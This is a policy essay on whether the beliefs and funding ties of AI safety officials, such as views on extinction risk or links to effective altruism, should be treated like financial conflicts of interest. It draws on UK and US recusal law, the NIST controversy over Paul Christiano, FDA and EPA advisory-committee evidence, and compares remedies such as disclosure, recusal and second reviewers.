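John Magill, an auditor rather than a judge, investigated Westminster City Council's policy of selling homes in areas where the ruling Conservatives wanted more votes. He announced his provisional findings at a televised press conference. The House of Lords thought he should not have sought this publicity. But he had made clear that the findings were provisional, and the Lords did not think a fair-minded observer would see a real possibility of bias.

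Published views can still disqualify a judge. In 1999 the Court of Appeal ordered a new trial of a personal injury claim because the part-time judge had written articles strongly critical of insurance companies. Nobody had suggested that he would profit or belonged to a campaign. The tone of the articles was enough to raise doubts about whether he could fairly judge a case in which an insurer would be paying.

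### Lord Hoffmann and Amnesty International

In November 1998 the House of Lords ruled by three votes to two that Augusto Pinochet, the former dictator of Chile, had no immunity from arrest and extradition. Amnesty International, the human rights group, had joined the case to argue against immunity. Pinochet's lawyers then learned that Lord Hoffmann, who had voted with the majority, was an unpaid director and the chair of a charity that Amnesty controlled. His wife also worked for Amnesty. A different panel of Lords set the decision aside in December.

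English law already disqualified judges automatically if they had a financial interest in a case, even a small one. In the leading case, from 1852, a Lord Chancellor had ruled in favour of a canal company in which he owned shares. The prosecution argued that the rule covered only financial interests, and Lord Hoffmann stood to gain no money.

The Lords rejected this argument because the rule rests on the principle that people should not judge their own cause. Amnesty was a party, and it wanted a ruling against immunity rather than money. A rule limited to financial interests would have missed the interest that mattered most in this case. The Lords therefore extended the rule to a judge who promotes the same cause as a party and helps to run an organisation closely linked to that party.

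The decision rested on Lord Hoffmann's role in an organisation closely tied to a party. It did not depend on actual bias, which nobody had alleged, and it did not disqualify judges merely for opposing torture or even for donating to Amnesty. In March 1999 a new panel of seven judges again allowed the extradition to proceed, although on much narrower grounds.

### Leaning towards a decision and having already made it

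British courts apply these rules more loosely to ministers, councillors and civil servants, who are supposed to have policies. In a 1947 case about a new town at Stevenage, the responsible minister had told a hostile public meeting that the project was "going to be done" before he had to consider objections to it. The House of Lords upheld his decision because his duty was to consider the objections genuinely, not to approach them like a judge.

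Courts now allow officials to lean towards one result if they are willing to change course (predisposition), but not to decide with a closed mind (predetermination). In 2008 the Court of Appeal upheld planning permission for a seafront development in Redcar because it required positive evidence of closed minds and found none. The councillors of the ruling coalition had backed the project and all voted for it shortly before an election.

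The Localism Act 2011 further protects councillors by providing that their earlier statements on a matter are not enough to prove that they had closed minds. The Act does not protect ministers or civil servants in this way, so someone challenging an official's decision on AI could still rely on the official's old articles, but would need to show that the official was unwilling to reconsider.

Courts are stricter when an administrator has a personal interest. A British official on the board of an AI safety nonprofit would probably have to stay out of a decision on its grant application, as Lord Hoffmann should have stayed out of Pinochet's case. The rule that automatically disqualified Hoffmann applies mainly to judges, but a fair-minded observer would probably still see a real possibility that the official was biased.

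### Limits on penalising beliefs

Employment law in both countries makes it difficult for a department to avoid these arguments by keeping people with strong views about AI out of sensitive jobs.

A US civil service rule, reproduced in Chan Robles' *5 C.F.R. Part 4*, prohibits racial, political and religious discrimination. The First Amendment also protects government employees' political beliefs and speech. In *Elrod v. Burns* (1976) and *Branti v. Finkel* (1980), the Supreme Court held that governments generally cannot dismiss staff because of the party they support, unless party loyalty is a proper requirement for the job. Under *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), when employees speak as citizens on public issues, courts weigh their right to speak against the government's need to run an effective service.

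An engineer at the US testing centre who once published an essay about extinction would therefore have a reasonable case against being dismissed for it. The centre's director would have a weaker case, because an administration can usually insist that its senior policy officials support its policies. According to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations, managers can also reassign work for the sake of appearances, but taking an official off one case is easier to defend than taking them off all work involving AI.

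British law more directly protects beliefs that are neither religious nor tied to a party. Tim Nicholson was head of sustainability at the property company Grainger until it made him redundant in 2008. He claimed that the company had discriminated against him for believing that people had a moral duty to prevent catastrophic climate change. In *Grainger v Nicholson* (2009), an appeal tribunal held that this could count as a philosophical belief if he genuinely held it. The tribunal set out five conditions, which courts now apply under the Equality Act 2010:

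- The person must genuinely hold the belief.
- It must be a belief, not just an opinion based on the information currently available.
- It must concern a weighty and substantial aspect of human life and behaviour.
- It must be serious, coherent and important.
- It must be worthy of respect in a democratic society and compatible with human dignity and other people's fundamental rights.

A belief that humanity must prevent extinction from AI could meet these conditions. It is serious and, like Nicholson's view of climate change, combines a scientific claim with a moral duty. Some people have changed careers because of AI risk, much as Nicholson changed how he travelled, ate and heated his home.

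The second condition is the hardest to meet. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent and revises the figure after each new study seems to have an opinion, not a protected belief. Officials who change their minds more readily are safer from a charge of predetermination, but they have a weaker claim to protection for their beliefs.

The Equality Act also covers a lack of belief, so a department could not safely ban people who don't fear extinction either. The department has more freedom to respond to what an official has said about a particular company. If an engineer has publicly accused a developer of fraud, moving the engineer off that developer's case protects the decision from a legal challenge and need not depend on the engineer's beliefs about extinction.

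### A warning about extinction, then a rule and a case

Neither government's testing body can punish a developer, so suppose Congress creates an agency to license frontier models. Farah joins it after writing a book arguing that advanced AI could cause human extinction. She owns no AI shares and belongs to no relevant organisation. In her first year, she helps draft a rule requiring safety tests before any frontier model is released. In her second year, she must decide whether Developer A broke that rule.

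| What Farah has said publicly | Can she work on the general rule? | Can she judge Developer A? |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI could cause human extinction | Yes | Yes |
| AI companies can't be trusted to test their own models | Yes | Probably |
| The government should refuse every licence Developer A requests (said before she took office) | Yes | Doubtful |
| Developer A broke the testing rule (said while the case was pending) | Yes, on later changes to it | No |

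Farah can draft the rule because her book is about legislative facts. The book is probably one reason the agency hired her. Developers would have to prove that her mind was unalterably closed, which would be difficult if she read their comments and gave reasons for rejecting them. British courts would also treat the book as evidence of a predisposition, not of a closed mind.

In the case against Developer A, her belief about extinction matters more if the rule requires her to judge whether a model is safe enough than if she only has to decide whether the company ran the required tests. Someone who fears extinction may demand a wider margin of safety. Even so, she has a general view about a type of technology and has not prejudged one company's conduct.

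The second statement in the table would have been harmless in most industries. But if only four companies build frontier models, a disinterested observer might take a remark about "AI companies" to mean Developer A, especially if Developer A had been in the news that week. The third is close to Khan's hope that the FTC would block Facebook's next acquisition, and commissioners disagreed about that. The fourth is like Dixon's speech, except that Farah named the company.

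The answers would change if Farah had helped run a nonprofit that joined the case against Developer A. In Britain, the *Pinochet* decision would be a strong argument against her judging the case, and in the United States, the impartiality rule would apply because the nonprofit was a party. If she had tested the disputed model herself in an earlier job, the 1966 ruling against Dixon would be the closest precedent, and she should leave the case to a colleague. Otherwise she can keep giving speeches about extinction, but she would be wise to stop commenting on individual developers once she takes the job, since any of them might later come before her.

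## Whether ideological ties should be treated as conflicts of interest

In March 2024, NIST employees threatened to resign if the US AI Safety Institute hired Paul Christiano, according to VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher*. They objected to his links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the best ways to help others, and with longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future, rather than to his investments. They feared that these links would compromise the institute's objectivity.

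The evidence for this revolt is thin. The article relied on at least two anonymous sources and did not say how many people had threatened to leave. One source said the agency had rushed Christiano through the hiring process without telling anyone. The article did not describe any decision he had made badly or was likely to make badly. It seems safe to conclude that some staff were unhappy, but not that the agency faced mass resignations.

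Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, the institute's director and Christiano had not replied when the article appeared. Raimondo confirmed the appointment in April, in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. She called the new leaders "the best in their fields" and did not mention the objections. As head of AI safety, Christiano would design and run tests of frontier models. He had led a team at OpenAI, founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and started a model-testing project that became the nonprofit METR.

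The ethics rules could deal with most of these ties. Christiano received a certificate of divestiture in 2024, and the impartiality rule covered any organisation he had left within the past year. But effective altruism is not an employer and cannot seek contracts or grants, so the rules did not cover his tie to it, which was the one that had upset the staff.

### The case for wider rules

Officials can have a strong personal stake in a belief. Suppose a researcher has argued for ten years that AI could cause human extinction, and her jobs, reputation and many of her friendships depend on people who agree. If she joins the government and finds that the danger is much smaller than she thought, saying so could harm her more than a failed test of a Microsoft model would harm an official with $20,000 of Microsoft stock. Yet the rules require only the shareholder to stay out of the test.

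*Beyond Money*, a 2020 article about doctors who refuse on moral grounds to provide some treatments, makes a similar argument. These doctors may gain recognition from colleagues who share their convictions, and they want to preserve their sense of integrity. The article concludes that such moral interests may be a stronger source of conflict than money.

The same pressures affect people who want AI to advance as fast as possible. If an investor known for attacking AI regulation joined the government, he would find it embarrassing to tell friends and business partners that a new model needs strict controls. He might also find it harder to raise money from them after leaving government.

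A second argument is that advisers who share a funder may not be independent. One philanthropy can fund a think tank, a fellowship and several research groups, whose staff then advise the government as if they were separate voices. Suppose five advisers each judge whether a model is safe, and each is wrong 30 percent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will be wrong about 16 percent of the time. If all five make the same mistakes, the majority will be wrong 30 percent of the time, no better than a single adviser. A common funder would rarely make advisers agree so completely, but it could make their majority less reliable than that of five independent advisers. A venture capital firm that pays for several groups campaigning against AI regulation could have the same effect.

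Current rules largely miss this problem, because they ordinarily ignore an employer's donors and look at one official at a time.

### The case against

Everyone who knows enough to work on AI policy has views about it. An official who thinks fears of extinction from AI are silly holds a view just as much as one who shares those fears. If a department treats only the second official as conflicted, it treats the first official's opinion as neutral without arguing for it.

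Experts also tend to have convictions about their subject. People rarely spend years learning how a model might help someone build a biological weapon unless they think the danger is serious. In the VentureBeat article, Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists called Christiano "extremely qualified" for the institute's work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, although he understood the scientists' apprehension about testing for hypothetical dangers. Similarly, many people who know how to quickly build data centres want the country to have more of them. A government that excluded both groups would lose much of the expertise it was trying to hire.

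A good reason to treat ideological ties differently from financial ones is that colleagues can argue with a belief. If an official says that a model is too dangerous to release, others can ask for the test results and dispute the reasoning, but they can't remove an official's interest in shares by arguing. That argument depends on somebody being able to see the reasoning, so it is weaker at a testing body that keeps its results secret.

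The most serious objection is that officials could use a vague test to remove their opponents. People do not agree on who counts as an effective altruist, so a department could include anyone who has donated to a charity the movement recommends, attended one of its conferences or shared a house with a member. An administration that dislikes AI companies' critics could use such a test to remove them from the testing centre, and its successor could do the same to everyone who had signed a letter opposing regulation. The administration that dropped Collin Burns in 2026 did so without a formal test.

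### The debate in medicine

People in medicine have argued for decades about whether ideological ties should count as conflicts of interest, because doctors who judge treatments often have both industry money and strong opinions. In an influential 1993 definition, the political theorist Dennis Thompson said that a conflict of interest exists when a secondary interest, such as money, tends to unduly influence professional judgment about a primary interest, such as a patient's welfare.

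Thompson's definition does not limit secondary interests to money. A 2009 Institute of Medicine report built on it, and its chapter *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* lists professional advancement, recognition and favours to friends as secondary interests. The chapter defends rules that focus on money because money is relatively "objective, fungible, and quantifiable", not because it is necessarily more corrupting.

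Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, make a stronger claim. They offer three rules of thumb for recognising a conflict:

- It is possible, at least in theory, to eliminate it.
- It pushes judgment in a consistent direction.
- It can have effects far beyond one person, as when a company sponsors a whole body of research.

Bero and Grundy think institutions should manage researchers' beliefs and experience by bringing in contrasting views rather than excluding people, because a researcher cannot discard a scientific education the way they can sell shares. They accept, however, that some personal relationships create conflicts.

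Bero and Grundy's first and third rules work well for AI. An official can give up a safety grant or leave a nonprofit's board, and a large funder can spread one outlook across many organisations. The second rule separates money from belief less clearly. Bero and Grundy say that nobody can predict the direction in which a personal interest will bias research, since a scientist can seek glory on either side of a dispute. That is true of ambition, but if someone has written a book about extinction, or one about the folly of regulation, it is easy to guess which way they will lean on a safety standard.

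Their best evidence is an analysis of cases in which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had experts step aside from its advisory committees for "intellectual conflicts of interest". Every case led to a decision that favoured industry, and the agency had never excluded an expert for supporting a drug. This shows that a neutrally worded rule about opinions can favour one side in practice, though it does not prove that the agency meant to help drug companies.

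Wiersma, Kerridge and Lipworth (2025), in *Understanding “interests”*, disagree with Bero and Grundy. They argue that status and belief strongly influence behaviour and that financial and non-financial interests are often intertwined. A safety researcher whose next grant depends on being known for a particular view has both kinds of interest. However, they also defend an account in which a conflict of interest exists whenever two of a person's concerns or obligations conflict. On that account, a doctor called away from routine work by a distressed child has a conflict of interest. This definition may help professionals reflect on their choices, but an ethics officer cannot use it to decide who should be recused.

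The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, distinguished bias from conflict of interest in their *Policy on Committee Composition and Balance and Conflicts of Interest* (2003), which they have since replaced. A conflict required an interest, usually financial, that a committee's work could directly affect. A fixed public position, or close identification with a group's views, was a possible source of bias. Bias did not normally disqualify anyone, and the Academies could balance it by appointing people with other views. But they would exclude someone too committed to a position to consider contrary evidence, much like an official with a closed mind in the prejudgment cases.

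Under the policy, an organisational role could turn a bias into a conflict. Its example was a person with a fixed position on an issue who was also the current president of a professional society that held the same position. On this approach, Christiano's links with effective altruism were a possible source of bias, but he might have had a conflict if he had been running an effective altruist organisation that campaigned for a particular testing standard the institute was considering.

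The National Academies' *Policy on Composition and Balance and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), which covers their oversight boards, keeps much of the distinction between financial conflicts and ideological ties. Members with a financial conflict cannot take part in a decision. Members who have published an opinion on a central issue, or who are officers of a nonprofit with a public position on it, must disclose this to their colleagues but can still take part fully.

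Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which writes guidelines for doctors, counts a clear opinion reached through one's own research as a "personal non-pecuniary interest", according to the 2015 study *Managing Conflicts of Interest in the UK National Institute for Health and Care Excellence*. Under a similar rule, a researcher who tested an AI model and found it dangerous would have an interest because of that research.

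### Votes on drug advisory committees

The FDA's advisory committees provide some of the best evidence on whether ties affect decisions, because their members vote on particular drugs and report their financial interests. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) examined whether members' votes were related to their financial ties to the drug's maker, its competitors or both. It covered 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011.

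| Member's financial ties | Odds of voting for the maker, compared with members without ties |
|---|---|
| Only to the drug's maker | 1.49 times as high |
| To the maker and its competitors | 1.16 times as high, which could easily be chance |
| Seat on an advisory board, only for the maker | 4.97 times as high |

Members overall had a 52 percent chance of voting for the maker, compared with 63 percent for those with ties only to the maker and 84 percent for those who sat only on its advisory boards, according to The New York Times' *Doctors’ Magical Thinking About Conflicts of Interest* (2014). Two earlier, smaller studies found no significant link between financial ties and votes, according to The Milbank Quarterly's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014).

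These figures do not show that the money changed anyone's mind. A company may invite doctors onto its board because they already like its drugs. The same uncertainty applies to safety grants, because philanthropies often fund people who already share their worries.

The finding about members with ties to several companies would be reassuring about an official choosing between competing labs, but less so about one deciding on a rule for all frontier developers, because an official with ties to four of them might want to shield all four from it.

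*Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (Cooper and Riskind, 2019) found a weak link between financial ties and votes for approval under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict. Under a broader definition, committee members with financial ties were less likely to vote for approval. Members' expertise explained their votes better than their financial ties did. When Congress passed a law that in effect excluded members with financial conflicts, the average expertise of committees fell sharply and votes for approval increased, contrary to what Congress had intended.

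An earlier version of the paper, *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees*, also found that links with advocacy groups were associated with whether members voted for or against approval. This is some evidence that ties to a cause matter. But many patient groups take money from drug companies, so a link with one may be partly a financial tie.

Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, studied the representatives at 234 FDA meetings between 2013 and 2022. At 38 percent of the meetings, at least one patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that received money from a drug company. At 11 percent, the money came from the maker of the drug under review. Donating to a group did not alone count as being active in it.

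The FDA deals with a type of tie that closely resembles the chain from a safety funder to a nonprofit to an official. It treats such a tie as a question of appearance and can authorise a representative who has one to take part under the impartiality rule. It has issued such authorisations for 27 percent of meetings and has never published them. Kanter and Mankowitz counted ties but did not test whether the ties changed votes.

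Evidence from medical guidelines is also uncertain. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* cites a 2020 review in which guidelines whose authors had conflicts were 26 percent more likely to make a favourable recommendation. The margin of error ran from 7 percent less likely to 69 percent more likely.

None of these studies separated the effect of belief from that of money or membership. They support strict rules for someone with an exclusive tie to one company, and they give good reason to ask who funds an adviser's organisation. They do not show how much an official's opinions about AI would distort a test result.

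### The EPA's ban on grant recipients

In October 2017, Scott Pruitt, then head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), barred scientists from serving on the agency's advisory committees while they held EPA grants. He said that members of three committees had received about $77 million in grants over three years, and that scientists who depended on the agency's money could not give it independent advice.

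This argument had some merit, because a scientist who hopes to renew a grant may hesitate to criticise the agency that awards it. But the ban did not apply to state, tribal and local agencies that received EPA grants. It also did not apply to scientists paid by the companies the EPA regulates, so a consultant to an oil company could stay even though a university researcher with a grant to study air pollution had to leave.

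Several groups of scientists and environmentalists sued. In February 2020, in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA*, a federal judge in New York ruled that the agency had not explained why it was abandoning its long-standing practice of letting grant recipients serve. She later cancelled the ban. In April, in *Physicians for Social Responsibility v. Wheeler*, the D.C. Circuit also found the agency's reasoning inadequate, because the EPA had not addressed federal ethics rules, under which grants did not generally disqualify advisers. The agency had also failed to consider whether the ban would exclude some of the best-qualified scientists, whose work it had judged good enough to fund. The EPA decided not to appeal the New York ruling.

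The courts did not rule out disqualifying advisers because of their funding, and an agency that gave better reasons might win. But the case shows the risk of a testing centre banning everyone with a grant from Coefficient Giving while still letting AI companies' staff advise it. The centre would lose one side of the argument and some of the few available experts. Banning both groups would be fairer, but in such a small field it might leave hardly anyone to advise the centre.

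The National Academies' 2025 policy does not treat research support as a conflict if the funder awarded it on merit and placed no restrictions on the research or its publication. Many government grants meet these conditions. An AI safety grant may meet them less clearly if the philanthropy behind it chooses grantees partly to advance its own view of AI, so an ethics officer has more reason to examine the terms of that grant than those of an EPA grant.

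### Comparing four remedies

Suppose three people join a centre that tests frontier models, chooses which dangers to test for and gives grants to outside researchers. Grace owns $60,000 of unlisted shares in one AI lab. Six months ago, Hassan left a nonprofit where a Coefficient Giving grant had paid his salary. Iris has no shares or grants, but has written a book urging the government to let companies develop AI as quickly as they can.

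| Remedy | Grace (lab shares) | Hassan (safety grant) | Iris (published views) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of affiliations | Not enough, because she can still profit | Useful, because current forms would not normally name the funder | Adds little to a published book |
| Balanced panel | Does not remove her financial interest | Helps if the other members have different funders | Works well |
| Recusal from decisions about a former funder or organisation | Too narrow, because she still owns the shares | Works well | Usually has nothing to cover |
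| Second reviewer | Does not replace a sale, recusal or waiver | Helps with judgments about safety | Helps with judgments about safety |

Disclosure should cover organisations and funders, not beliefs. Hassan could name the philanthropy that paid for his job. Asking Iris to declare her opinions would add nothing to what the centre can learn from her book. A government list of employees' opinions would also help anyone planning a purge, and could lead to legal trouble over protected beliefs. Even for Hassan, disclosure alone is a weak remedy, since the experiments with coin jars suggest that advisers can become more biased after admitting a conflict.

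The US Federal Advisory Committee Act requires committees to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented", as the National Academies' *Political and Professional Considerations in the Appointment of Federal Advisory Committee Members* (2005) explains. In March 2020, in another challenge to the EPA's ban, a federal appeals court held that judges could review whether an agency had met the requirement. But the Act covers committees that include outsiders, not an agency's own staff, so it would not have applied to Christiano's post.

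A centre could put Iris on an advisory committee with someone who fears extinction. It would also need people who worry mainly about discrimination, fraud or misinformation, because a panel made up only of people focused on extinction or rapid growth could ignore all three. The centre should check the members' funders as well as their employers. Four people from four nonprofits would add less balance than they seemed to if one philanthropy funded all four groups.

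Balance cannot fix Grace's problem, because if the centre added a shareholder in a rival lab, both could gain from a weak safety standard. Undisclosed interests can also undermine a panel that looks balanced. POGO (2021) complained that such interests had damaged the credibility of the National Academies' advice, citing a drug-pricing report that cost taxpayers $1.2 million.

**Narrow recusal** suits Hassan best. He is already recused for one year from matters involving his old nonprofit, and the centre could extend this to any funder that had paid for his post or supplied most of the nonprofit's budget. He would stay out of a joint project with Coefficient Giving, but could still test models and draft standards. The same rule should apply to someone from a think tank that depends on a technology investor. But for Grace, narrow recusal would be much weaker than section 208, which also covers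 tests and standards that would affect her lab's value.

This kind of recusal would be most useful for grant decisions. In December 2023, members of the House science committee from both parties criticised NIST for not being transparent about planned AI safety research grants. VentureBeat reported that their concern centred on a possible award to RAND, a think tank with links to effective altruism. An official who had recently worked at RAND, or for its main AI funder, could have left that decision to others and kept the rest of the job.

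A second reviewer is more useful for the judgments officials still make under recusal rules. Hassan might set a low threshold for calling a model dangerous and Iris a high one, even if both are honest. The centre could ask someone with different views and a different funder to assess the same results before seeing the first reviewer's conclusion. If the two disagreed, they would have to explain why in writing, so the director could see whether they disagreed about the evidence or about how much risk to accept. This takes time and a second expert, so the centre should save it for important decisions, such as whether to warn other agencies about a model.

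In Christiano's case, the institute could have combined the last two remedies without having to decide whether he was an effective altruist. He could have recused himself from decisions about any grant to the Alignment Research Center or METR, and a NIST scientist from outside the institute could have reviewed his choice of tests.
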